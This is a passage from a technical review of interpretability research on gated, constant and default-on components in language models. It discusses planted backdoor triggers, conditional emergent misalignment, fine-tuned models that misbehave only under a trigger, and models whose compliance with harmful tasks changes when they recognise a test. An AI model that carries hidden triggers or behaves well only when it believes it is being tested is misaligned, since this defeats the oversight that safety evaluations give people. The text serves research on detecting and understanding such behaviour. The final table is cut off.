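Macar and colleagues call the resets in the table's middle column "ablation", which is easy to misread in the case of the gates. An injection suppresses the gates, so resetting them to their uninjected level turns them back on. A reader who assumes that ablation sets a feature to zero would conclude that the gates cause detection, when they prevent it. In the right-hand column, the researchers turned the gates down without an injection, and the model began to report injections that hadn't happened.

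A different test would be to set the gates to zero during an injection. The main gate still had an activation of about 2,000 in the injected runs, so it was only partly suppressed. If the account is right, removing the remaining activation should make the model report injections more often.

Looking only for newly active components can miss the cause of a "Yes". Much of what made the answer positive was a drop in the push towards "No". Changing 200 of the features that push towards "Yes" did almost nothing in either direction, even though some of these features seem like natural candidates for the cause because they respond to emphatic turns in informal text, as some of the evidence carriers do.

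Resetting the gates lowered detection by 29.4 percentage points, and the reverse swap raised it by up to 25.1. The similar sizes suggest that the gates have about the same downstream gain in both contexts, and so most of the difference between contexts comes from the gates' output. This inference is only approximate, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't change in proportion to the features behind it.

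The correlation between the main gate's activity and a concept's detection rate was only −0.23, so that gate is a poor guide to which concepts the model will detect. The gates mainly affect whether the model reports an injection, and resetting them left much of the information about the concept intact. When the researchers started the model's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought, it named the right concept in 57.7% of runs normally and 46.2% with the gates reset.

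Gemma seems to have at least one other default that reduces detection. At a lower injection strength, removing the directions associated with refusing harmful requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The gate's inverted V remained after this change, so the gates are not simply part of the refusal mechanism.

### Why no single head mattered

Macar and colleagues found no individual attention head that was critical in Gemma 3 27B. For the 50 heads with the highest estimated influence, they tested whether a simple classifier could separate detected from undetected concepts better after a head had added its output than before. Accuracy fell by 0.1% on average. Replacing the output of a whole attention layer also had little effect. In three smaller models, however, Zou and colleagues found groups of gate heads and router heads that controlled a similar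 report.

One possible explanation is redundancy, since Zou's team changed 32 heads at once. When the researchers estimated the attention layers' contributions collectively, they found that these layers did help carry the signal in Gemma.

The location of the injection may matter more. Zou's team injected at one earlier word, so attention had to carry the signal to the end of the prompt. In the Gemma experiment, the vector was still present where the model began its answer, so the MLP layers there could respond to it directly.

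A third experiment shows that a signal can reach the answer through attention alone. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first turn of a conversation, then removed the vector before asking about the injection. The model could therefore detect the injection only by attending to the earlier tokens. With the question alone, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without. When the prompt also included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the probability was 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without.

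The researchers also read the answer from intermediate layers by treating each layer's state as if it were the final layer's. The signal appeared around layer 48 of 64, peaked around layers 58 to 62 and dropped sharply in the last two or three. This is consistent with a default "no" that takes effect late in the network. However, this method doesn't identify the component responsible or show that anything switches off when the model outputs "yes".

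The heads and the gate features could therefore be two steps of one process, with heads moving the evidence to the last token and MLP features turning it into an answer. But the tasks and models differ, so the mechanisms may be different too. To find out, researchers could inject a concept at a single earlier word in Gemma 3 27B and swap groups of heads, once with the gate features free to change and once with them held fixed. If the heads' effect disappeared when the gate features were fixed, the heads would be acting through them.

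### When restoring one component is not enough

A default behavior may depend on several components at once, so turning one back on may not restore it. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, studied features that support a model's refusal of harmful requests but can be suppressed by other features. In Gemma 2 2B, returning one silenced feature to its earlier level restored refusal in only 27 of 182 cases (14.8%). They interpret this as a distributed conjunction rather than a single gate.

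When an effect requires several components to be active together, as in an AND gate, restoring one does little while others are still off. A weak result therefore doesn't show that the component is irrelevant. In Gemma 3, resetting the gate features worked much better, but the researchers reset up to 200 of them at once.

### Tests for a default-on component

The first step is to record the component's baseline activation on inputs that resemble the trigger inputs but lack the condition. If researchers have found only prompts that produce the behaviour, they can build matched prompts that don't, list the features active on those, and check which weaken when the condition is present. The comparison should cover more than one kind of text, because a component can be on by default in conversations and off elsewhere.

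Researchers should then intervene in both directions. Restoring the component to its resting level when the condition is present should remove the behaviour, and lowering it to its suppressed level when the condition is absent should produce the behaviour. A gated component would also pass both tests, so researchers also need to measure the resting level or zero-ablate the component in each context. They should always state the replacement value, because some ablations turn a component on.

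Removing the suppressor shows why the component became silent. Suppose its output is

$$o = \max(0,\; d - s)$$

where $d$ is the drive from features that activate it and $s$ is the suppression from features that inhibit it. At rest, $d$ is 2 and $s$ is 0, so the output is 2. The output could fall to 0 because $s$ has risen to 3 or because $d$ has dropped to 0. Removing the suppressor brings the output back to 2 in the first case and changes nothing in the second, where the component has simply lost its input.

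Removing part of the suppression raises the output above zero only if the remaining suppression is smaller than the drive. With a drive $d$ of 2 and a suppression $s$ of 3, removing a quarter of the suppression leaves 2.25, and the output stays at 0. Researchers who test suppressors one at a time could therefore miss all of them. Recording $d - s$ before the cutoff at zero avoids this, because that value rises from −1 to −0.25.

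A suppressor may also affect the behaviour without acting through the default-on component. Researchers can check this by removing the suppressor while holding the component at its suppressed level. In Gemma 3, resetting the carriers reduced detection about as much as resetting the gates, as expected if the carriers act mainly through the gates. If resetting the carriers still reduced detection with the gates held at their suppressed level, the carriers would also have to affect the answer in some other way.

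## Whether fine-tuning adds a constant or a switch

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The original model is usually still available, so researchers can run both versions on the same text and subtract their activations:

$$\delta(x) = h_{\text{tuned}}(x) - h_{\text{original}}(x)$$

Training has added a constantly active component if the difference $\delta$ is the same on every text, and a gated one if $\delta$ stays near zero until some condition holds. As with the code head, behaviour alone can't distinguish the two, because a model that misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain phrase could have learned either.

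### What an adapter can add

Most experiments on this question use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition, called an adapter, to some of the weight matrices. For an input $x$, an adapter of rank $r$ adds

$$\Delta(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i\,(a_i\cdot x)$$

*Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) treats each term of an adapter as a steering vector $b_i$ whose strength $a_i\cdot x$ depends on the input. A term can therefore learn to be a constant, where $a_i\cdot x$ is, for example, about 2 on every text, or a switch, where it is 0 on most texts and 4 on a few. The direction $b_i$ is the same in both cases, so they differ only in how the strength varies across texts.

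### One direction on unrelated texts

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied models that learn more from fine-tuning than any single example contains. For instance, a model trained on the distances between "City 12345" and other cities may then be able to name the city. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on four such tasks: identifying cities from distances, describing functions from their inputs and outputs, consistently choosing risky (or safe) options, and choosing risky options only when a trigger was present.

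An adapter on a single layer often did as well as adapters on every layer, so the researchers could study one adapter on its own. They recorded the vector it added at each of the last 20 tokens of a training example and of an unrelated passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleets. Almost all of the 780 pairs among these 40 vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value. The adapters had rank 64 and could have added vectors in many directions, so the method didn't guarantee this result.

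However, taking the absolute value removes the sign, so two vectors pointing in opposite directions count as parallel. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so an adapter that added a tiny vector on text about Nelson and a large one on the training example would give the same plot. Wang and colleagues allow for this, describing the addition as possibly conditional.

A better test of constancy is to replace the adapter with a fixed vector. The researchers averaged the directions of the adapter's additions, scaled the result to the additions' average strength along that direction, and added it to the original model. On a task about the function $3x+2$, these vectors matched the adapter in early layers, although the results varied more and generalised less well. Vectors trained from scratch did at least as well as the adapters on the three tasks without a trigger.

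On the city and function tasks, the researchers added the trained vector only at the codename's tokens, so they supplied part of the condition themselves. A constant that works also may not be the one that fine-tuning found. On the function task, vectors trained with different random seeds had little similarity to each other.

### A constant that behaves like a switch

Wang and colleagues found that a model can learn behaviour that seems to need a switch from a vector that is always added. They trained a single vector for a task in which the model has to choose the risky option when a trigger is present and the safe option otherwise. They added this vector at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger, and the model's accuracy was about 1.0 on new examples of the same kind.

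The vector enters only at the last token, so the activations at the trigger's own tokens are exactly those of the original model. The proposed explanation is that the vector changes what existing attention heads look for. If $h$ is the state at the last token, $v$ the added vector and $k_j$ the key of an earlier token, then, leaving out normalisation, a head's attention score for that token becomes

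$$(h+v)W_Q\cdot k_j = hW_Q\cdot k_j + vW_Q\cdot k_j$$

The second term is the change due to the vector. It can be large for the trigger's key and small for all others, even though $v$ never changes. Increasing the trigger's score by 5 raises a head's attention to the trigger from 1% to about 60%. If the trigger's value vector pushes towards risky answers, the head will write that push to the last token. A prompt without the trigger has no matching key, so the head behaves much as before.

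To test this, the researchers ran one half of the query-key swaps described earlier, replacing the steered model's queries at the last token with the original model's. Doing this in every layer stopped the trigger from working. The vector remained in the residual stream and could still act on the MLP layers, so the change in attention appears to be necessary for the trigger to work.

Wang and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. The swap replaced the queries of all heads at once, so it doesn't show which heads are responsible or whether they attend to the trigger. A more specific test would measure attention to the trigger's tokens and then block only that attention.

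If the explanation is right, the added vector is constant, but its downstream gain depends on the context. The heads that read the trigger are gated. Whether the change from fine-tuning is constant or gated therefore depends on which component is being described.

The experiment shows only that a constant can produce this behaviour. Wang and colleagues did not include the trigger task when they compared adapter directions, so an ordinary adapter trained on the same task may learn a real detector.

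The task was designed to test whether the model would report that it had a trigger, and the model failed. Both the adapter and the vector scored below the original model on this test, despite nearly perfect accuracy on the choices themselves. Since the adapter failed too, the vector's failure doesn't show that a constant is too simple for self-report.

### Reporting one's own behaviour

In a follow-up, *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) studied self-report in settings where it does work. They fine-tuned models to take risky gambles, to write insecure code, or to get a user to say a secret word ("ring" or "spring"), then asked the models about these habits. The table gives the share of answers that described the trained behaviour correctly.

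| What was added to the model | Gambles | Code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapters in all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 adapter in one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Main direction of the adapter's changes, as a fixed vector | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Fixed vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

A rank-1 adapter can write along only one direction, so finding a single main direction is almost guaranteed. The more informative result is that replacing the adapter's variable strength with a fixed one works nearly as well.

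The vectors for gambles and code had little in common, with cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19, and using one domain's vector in the other gave scores of only 0.10 to 0.22. This counts against a general self-awareness direction. A constant push towards risk-related words is a simpler explanation and seems at least as likely. It would produce the right answer to one of the questions, whether the model prefers risk or safety, even if the model knew nothing about its own habits.

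### Trained bias vectors

Constants can also explain changes that look much more complex than a preference. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) froze all of a model's weights and used reinforcement learning to train only one added vector per layer. On standard math tests, this matched the performance of fully fine-tuned models. The vectors contain no information about any particular problem, so the original model must already have been able to do most of the reasoning.

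Such a vector resembles a bias, the constant term that many network layers already include, but its position in the network matters. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) shows that a vector added directly to the residual stream can move in any direction during training. The effect of a bias inside a layer, by contrast, must first pass through the rest of that layer's computation.

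The effect of a constant doesn't stay constant as it passes through later layers. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), the shift from a single trained vector spread out in later layers and became nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained for those layers. If a researcher measures $\delta$ ten layers after the layer where training added a constant, $\delta$ may therefore vary a lot between texts. A small or variable average at one layer isn't evidence against a constant at an earlier layer.

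### How much of the change is constant?

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a learned behaviour lies along the direction of the average change. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with a trait, such as a love of cats, writes lists of numbers, and a "student" copy of the original model picks up the trait by training on them. The student's average change pointed in much the same direction as the average effect of telling the teacher to love cats.

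The researchers then reset the component of the student's activations along its average change to the original model's value, which removed more than half of the trait. Adding the average change to the original model produced the trait, but in Qwen 2.5-7B less strongly than training had. Across 16 animals, those whose vectors worked best on the original model also tended to be the ones that training passed on (a correlation of 0.75).

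A constant vector therefore accounts for much of the effect but not all of it. The reset also removes any variation along the same direction, so "more than half" includes both the constant part and any such variation.

Training an adapter may favour constants. When Blank and colleagues trained all of the weights instead, the trait no longer transferred in any of the three models they tested, and the steering vector appeared more weakly and less consistently. Results from adapters may therefore overstate how often fine-tuning in general works by adding a constant.

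### Traces on unrelated text

If training adds a constant, it should be visible even on text unrelated to the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for one in 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They averaged $\delta$ over the first few tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts, then translated the average into related words and used it as a steering vector.

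For a model trained on false baking facts, the words included "Culinary", and steering made it write about cakes when asked for a joke. An AI agent that saw these results and could ask the models five questions identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

The researchers also tested whether the models use the constant by resetting the part of the activations along the average difference to its original value. This made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data, but slightly better on ordinary web text for the Qwen and Llama models. The Gemma model's predictions on web text got slightly worse, but about as much as when the researchers reset unrelated directions.

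They regard the trace as a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a bias towards cakes at every token lowers the loss, and the data contains no other text on which that bias would raise it. Mixing in ordinary text supplies such examples. Even a small amount weakened the traces, and with equal amounts the agent could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. One Llama model also learned the false facts less well, so its trace was weaker partly because it had learned less. Broad training for chat left little or no trace.

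A clear trace shows that the change has a constant part. The rest may still be large, because averaging over unrelated texts cancels or dilutes whatever depends on a condition. So a missing trace could mean either that the model changed very little or that the change has become conditional.

### When mixed data makes behaviour conditional

Some fine-tuned behaviour depends on context. The best-studied case is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Developers can reduce this by mixing in harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, or using a training prompt that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to learn it as a default. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that after any of these three methods, the model can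 still misbehave when a certain condition is met.

In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes in which only the fish dishes were harmful. None of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% were when it was a fishing trip. In another experiment, the training data mixed insecure code with harmless conversations. The rate of misaligned answers to ordinary questions stayed below 0.4%, but asking for the answer to be formatted like code raised it above 20% in many of the mixtures.

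The trigger condition often covered more prompts than the training data did. After training under a special prompt, some models also misbehaved under harmless prompts with similar wording, and even under prompts with the opposite meaning. Results varied widely between training runs, so a trigger found in one model may not work in another trained in the same way.

*When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that lengthening the test prompts is also enough to substantially change the measured misalignment rates of two Qwen models. A long prompt that resembles the training data should therefore have an equally long control prompt. The fishing question avoids this problem because it differs from the road-trip question by a single word.

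Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, showed that harmless data can create the trigger condition. They trained a model on number lists written by a copy of itself instructed to answer in German. Every prompt in this data contained the trigger name, Michael. The trained model never answered in German. They then added number lists for other users, written by the model without those instructions. With enough of this added data, the model answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

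The extra training steps can't explain this, because training for just as long on the first set alone produced no German. Replacing the contrasting lists with general instructions also produced none. In a small image classifier, adding contrasting images similarly raised the effect of a trigger patch on new digits from 9.8% to 60.5%.

Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a regression that has two possible causes for the trait, the task and the trigger. In the first set the two always occur together, so the data can't separate them, and the model picks whichever explanation needs the smaller change. Let $a$ be the cost of attributing the trait to the task and $c$ the cost of attributing it to the trigger. When there are many examples with the trait, the share attributed to the trigger is

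$$\frac{a+s}{a+s+c}$$

where $s$ stands for the amount of contrasting data, weighted by how similar it is to the rest. With $a=1$, $c=30$ and no contrasting data, the trigger gets only 3%. The contrasting examples show the task without the trait, which makes the task a costly explanation. With $s=300$, the trigger gets 91%.

The formula also explains why the first model showed no German. It had tied the trait to continuing number lists, but the test questions were ordinary conversation. So this change was also conditional, but on the task instead of the name. The regression doesn't explain why one model learned the trait from a large enough first set without any contrasting data.

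This fits the traces on unrelated text. Training on ordinary data penalizes a constant push, so the model either learns less or restricts the push to some condition. But Dubiński, Clarke and their colleagues measured only behaviour, so their models may contain either a new detector for the trigger or a constant that existing heads turn into a conditional response, as in Wang's experiment.

### Looking for the switch inside the model

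In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) built an adapter in which a switch would be easier to find. Each unit has a condition direction $a_i$ and a steering direction $b_i$, as in ordinary LoRA, but its strength can't be negative, and only the few strongest units are active at each token. They trained three models to follow instructions normally after one tag and to repeat a hateful phrase after another.

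Zeroing 1.2% to 6.8% of the units was enough to stop the phrase completely in the test prompts. In ordinary adapters, this took 21% to 39%. When the adapter covered several layers, removing the responsible units barely affected the models' ability to follow instructions.

Setting a unit to zero is easy to interpret here because it returns the unit's contribution to what it was before fine-tuning. The design makes gating likely, but a unit could still be among the strongest at every token and matter only after the trigger. Recording each unit's strength after both tags would show whether it is gated.

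Attention patterns also don't show whether fine-tuning added a constant or a switch. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined BERT language models with a planted trigger. When the trigger was present, some attention heads concentrated on it far more than in a clean model. A constant change to the queries would also have this effect.

The clearest evidence of a detector comes from triggers planted during the original training. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), a nine-token Latin phrase makes an 8-billion-parameter model switch from English to French. Heads in the first 10% to 20% of layers read the tokens in order and combine them into a signal at the last position. Later layers carry that signal forward and turn it into French. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) also locates the signal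 in early layers, and finds that some of the heads involved also handle ordinary French or German. Fine-tuning is much shorter and usually changes fewer weights, so it may not build a similar detector.

### Testing a fine-tuned model

Researchers can start by running the original and fine-tuned models on unrelated text, and on matched prompts with and without the suspected trigger. It is best to measure the difference where training changed the weights, because later layers can make a constant look variable. For an adapter, researchers can record the vector it adds. If training changed all of the weights, they can give the old and new versions of a layer the same input and subtract the outputs.

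The second step is to check direction and size separately. A useful measure is the share of the change's mean squared length that its average accounts for, $\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2/\overline{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}$. The table shows this share for three hypothetical changes along a vector $v$ of length 1, each measured on two texts.

| Change on the two texts | Absolute cosine | Average change | Share explained by the average |
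|---|---|---|---|
| $2v$ and $2v$ | 1 | $2v$ | 100% |
| $0.1v$ and $3.9v$ | 1 | $2v$ | 53% |
| $2v$ and $-2v$ | 1 | 0 | 0% |

All three have the same cosine, but only the first is a constant. The second is a switch with the same average as the constant.

The third step applies mean ablation to the effect of training by holding the change at its average over prompts without the suspected trigger. If the model still responds to the trigger, the added component works as a constant and the switch is elsewhere. If the response disappears, it depended on the component's variation, so the component is gated. If several layers have adapters, researchers should fix all of them at once, since one left free could still detect the trigger.

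This differs from the resets by Blank, Minder and their colleagues, which return one direction to its original value. A reset tests whether the model depends on that direction, and it removes the change whether it is a constant or a switch.

If the constant is enough, the fourth step is to insert the original model's queries at the last token, first in all layers and then in one layer or head at a time. If this stops the response, attention to the trigger should also fall. If the response persists, the next step is to insert the original model's keys and values at the trigger's tokens, because an adapter that acts at every token may have changed those too.

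The order of the last two steps matters because a real detector may also act by changing later queries, for example by writing a vector to the last token only when the trigger is present. Restoring the original queries would then stop the response, as it did in Wang's experiment, even though the change was not constant.

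## Predicting behaviour on new kinds of input

Several diagnoses of the code head in Llama 2-7B may fit its behaviour on all the code and prose that researchers have tested and still give different predictions for untested kinds of text, such as spreadsheet formulas.

### What each diagnosis predicts

A constantly active component writes roughly the same output on a new kind of input. The effect of that output depends on whether later components respond to it, so predicting the effect also requires a hypothesis about what they respond to. This also applies when fine-tuning adds a constant vector that existing heads turn into a conditional response.

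A gated component acts wherever its detector fires. If a code detector responds to indentation, for example, the component will also act on an indented poem. A default-on component acts unless its suppressor responds, so it may keep running when the condition that normally turns it off appears in an unfamiliar form.

| Diagnosis | Prediction for a new input | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
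| Tonically active | The output stays in its usual range, and the effect depends on later components | The output clearly leaves that range |
| Gated by condition C | The output rises if C holds and stays at rest otherwise | The output stays at rest although C holds, or rises without it |
| Default-on, suppressed by C | The output falls if C holds and stays high otherwise | The output stays high although C holds, or falls without it |

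One clear change in output refutes the first diagnosis. A mismatch in either of the other rows refutes only the stated condition, because the component may respond to a different one.

Suppose that in all the tested texts, the code was indented and the prose was not. Then any of the components T, G and D from the earlier examples could explain why the readout is 3 higher on code. T always outputs 2, and later layers use this output on anything they process as code. G switches on for indentation. D lowers the readout except when indentation switches it off. A spreadsheet formula is code without indentation, so it distinguishes all three.

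| | T | G | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution on prose | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Contribution on indented code | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Output on the formula | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Contribution on the formula | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Change after zeroing the component on the formula | −3 | 0 | +3 |

Behaviour alone is enough to distinguish T from G and D, because only T raises the readout above its level on prose. Telling G from D requires measuring or zeroing the output. T's predicted contribution also assumes that later layers treat a formula as code. If they use indentation too, T contributes nothing and the model behaves as it would with G, although T's output is still 2.

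### Which retrieval heads act at each step

Retrieval heads copy information from earlier in a long text. Researchers usually find them by averaging over many examples and listing the heads that copy most often. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well such a fixed list matches the heads that copy at each step. They hid a random string in a long document and asked the model for it. They counted a head as active if the token it attended to most was in the hidden sentence and matched the token the model was about to write.

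The table compares the active heads with the 20 heads and the 100 heads that ranked highest on average. Overlap is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

| Model | Active at an average step | Active at least once | Overlap with top 20 | Overlap with top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 | 238 of 1,024 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.7 | 149 of 672 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
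| Qwen3-8B | 20.2 | 415 of 1,152 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.2 | 172 of 1,600 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 | 176 of 768 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

The active heads changed quickly, with an overlap of only 0.28 to 0.51 between consecutive steps, so an average mispredicts individual steps. In Llama-3.1-8B, an overlap of 0.35 means that the top 20 included roughly nine of the 13 active heads, and more than half of the 20 were inactive.

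The list of the top 100 heads appears to include most of the active ones, although Lin and colleagues interpret its lower overlap with them as a sign that even a longer list leaves most of them out. If all 13 active heads were among the top 100, the overlap would be only 0.13, and the measured value was 0.12. The same calculation puts about 90% or more of the active heads in the top 100 for all five models. A long fixed list is thus a good guide to which heads can retrieve, but not to which ones will do so at a given step, as one would expect if the heads are gated.

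To test whether the active heads matter, the researchers ran each step twice, first to identify the active heads and then with those heads masked. With them masked, Llama-3.1-8B failed at almost every document length and position they tried. Masking an equal number of heads, chosen either from the fixed list or at random, caused failures in only some of these cases. In another test, accuracy fell from 100% to zero as the number of masked heads rose to 20. Other heads started to retrieve, including several from the top 20, but they did not make up for the loss.

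This comparison favours the active heads. The researchers chose them after the first run had shown which heads were attending to the right token. They also matched the number of masked heads only on average. The number of active heads varied a lot between steps (a standard deviation of 7.7 in Llama-3.1-8B), so the fixed mask removed too few heads at steps where many were active.

The yes-or-no score probably exaggerates the switching as well. A head stops counting as active when its strongest attention moves to a neighbouring token, even if it still attends to the right one almost as much. The score also doesn't measure the head's output, so it can't show that a head scored as inactive is near its resting level.

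Knowing which heads are active has had modest practical value so far. The researchers used five heads to choose which passages a model could reread while answering questions that combine several facts. Llama-3.1-8B answered 45.6% of questions correctly when the heads were predicted at each step, compared with 39.8% when they were fixed. Three other models gained less than two percentage points from prediction, and Llama-3.2-3B did better with fixed heads (42.8% against 38.4%).

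A fixed list of heads can also transfer well to new tasks. *DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took retrieval heads that the same researchers had earlier found on one set of questions and used them unchanged on many other tasks. In one task, Qwen3-8B had to follow a path through a list of connections. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, the model's accuracy at a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, the heads still ranked the correct connection among the top 5%, but their attention to it dropped sharply.

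In longer texts, the heads kept their preferences but responded less strongly. A test on short texts would have predicted which item the heads favour, but it would also have wrongly predicted that the model would answer correctly. When Ye and colleagues made all heads attend more to the tokens the retrieval heads favoured, performance on two long-text benchmarks improved by up to 25% in relative terms.

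### Circuits found on one set of prompts

Researchers often describe a behaviour by its circuit, the set of components and connections that produce it. Whether a circuit found on one set of prompts applies to another depends heavily on how much the prompts differ.

Rewording an instruction may barely change the circuit a model uses. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines circuits that models use to rate sentences. On one task in Qwen2.5-7B, the circuits for two wordings of the instruction shared 74.9% of their connections. Circuits from two halves of the same dataset shared only 65% to 70%, so the new wording made no more difference than new data. Renaming the prompt's field labels as well had a larger effect, with an overlap of 39% to 56% in one comparison.

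A new sentence template can change almost the entire circuit traced for a task. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) traced a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that required GPT-2 Small to match a verb to its subject. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. In one case, a circuit that should have promoted plural verbs promoted singular verbs when they applied it to a different prompt.

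Wu and colleagues also tested whether models with few nonzero weights use one circuit for all templates. Circuits for different templates did overlap more in these models, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks. In one of the tasks tested, the overlap between templates rose by about as much as the overlap between unrelated tasks. The extra overlap may therefore mean only that each component has more functions.

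The scores behind the circuits multiply the change in a connection's activation by its gradient, so a connection can drop out of a circuit because either the change or the gradient is smaller. These results therefore don't show that components switch on and off between templates. Measuring the output in both templates would show which of the two is responsible.

A circuit may not work on new prompts even if the model's internal representation stays stable. *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) covers tasks involving items in a circular order, such as weekdays and months. In a Qwen model, seven circuits were sufficient on the prompts used to select them, but only three scored above 0.80 on new prompts. The circular arrangement of the activations carried over in all seven tasks.

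Transfer may also work in only one direction. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), swapping a verb-agreement circuit's activations between templates generally worked about as well as swapping them within one template. But activations from the simplest template did not work in the others, although theirs worked in it. The longer templates may need information that the activations from a simple sentence lack. The circuit also did not explain the behaviour when an adverb came before the verb.

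A circuit may predict failure better than success. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same arithmetic problems in digits and in words. For each model, they compared the 1% of MLP units that mattered most for digits with the 1% that mattered most for words.

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the circuit for digits | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
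|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

When a problem written in words barely activated the circuit for digits, the model's answer was almost always wrong. When the problem did activate the circuit, a correct answer was more likely but not guaranteed. This resembles an AND gate, since a correct answer requires the circuit and other things as well.

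Sometimes the model's uncertainty about the next token predicted correctness better than the circuit did. In Llama-3.1-8B, uncertainty accounted for much more of the variation in correctness than the circuit in Spanish (20.4% against 5.3%) and about as much in English (11.9% against 11.0%). Uncertainty can be measured in a normal run, without any knowledge of the circuit. Both measures require running the model on the new problems, so neither can predict its behaviour from the old problems alone.

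The overlap between two circuits can be a misleading guide to whether they transfer. *Discursive Circuits* (2025) studies relations between sentences, such as cause and effect. Circuits from one dataset worked well on three others, but among the relations within the original dataset, circuits with more overlap did not transfer better. Running a circuit on the new prompts tests transfer more directly than counting shared connections.

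### What a sample can rule out

Sampling can limit how often a component fires, but only on the kind of text sampled. If it fires on a share $p$ of inputs, the chance that it never fires in $n$ independent samples is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a component never fires in 10,000 samples, the upper limit on its firing rate for such inputs is about 0.03%, which still allows 300 firings in a million inputs. The same calculation works for a component that seems constant. If its output stays within a preset range on all 10,000 samples, the upper limit on how often it leaves that range on such inputs is also about 0.03%.

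Neighbouring tokens are not independent, because they share a topic, a format and often a trigger. If 10,000 tokens come from 20 documents, counting them as 20 samples is safer, and this raises the limit to about 14%.

A larger problem is that the limit doesn't apply to kinds of text missing from the sample. Suppose 2% of a model's inputs in normal use are spreadsheets, and the sample contained none. The component could fire on every spreadsheet, for a total rate of about 2%, and collecting more text of the kinds already sampled would never reveal it. A planted trigger is even harder to find, since random text would practically never contain the nine-token Latin phrase described earlier.

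Spreading the samples over more kinds of text can therefore be better. With 1,000 samples from each of ten kinds, the limit for any one kind is 0.3%, or about 0.5% if all ten limits must hold together with 95% confidence. These limits are weaker than the 0.03% limit, but they cover ten kinds of text.

### Good behaviour that depends on signs of a test

Safety tests raise the same problem for a model's behaviour as a whole. A model may refuse harmful requests in any context, or only when it detects a test. If it detects every test, the results will be the same in both cases, just as mean ablation can't distinguish a constantly active component from a gated one when every prompt contains the trigger.

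*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), argues that test results can be misleading when a model recognises the test and also acts on that recognition. If ordinary tasks make the model suspect a test just as often, its behaviour in tests may still be representative. To check this, AISI collected records of its own staff using a coding assistant.

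Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, directly changed the models' recognition of tests. They trained a classifier to distinguish passages of reasoning that mentioned a possible test from passages that didn't. They then either added the classifier's direction to the MLP weights that matched it best or subtracted it from them. The models received harmful tasks that required a tool, such as forging a transcript from a real university. The table gives the percentage of tasks the models carried out.

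| Model | Unchanged | Recognition suppressed | Recognition increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2 | 28.8 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1 | 41.8 | 22.2 |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0 | 9.3 | 27.5 |

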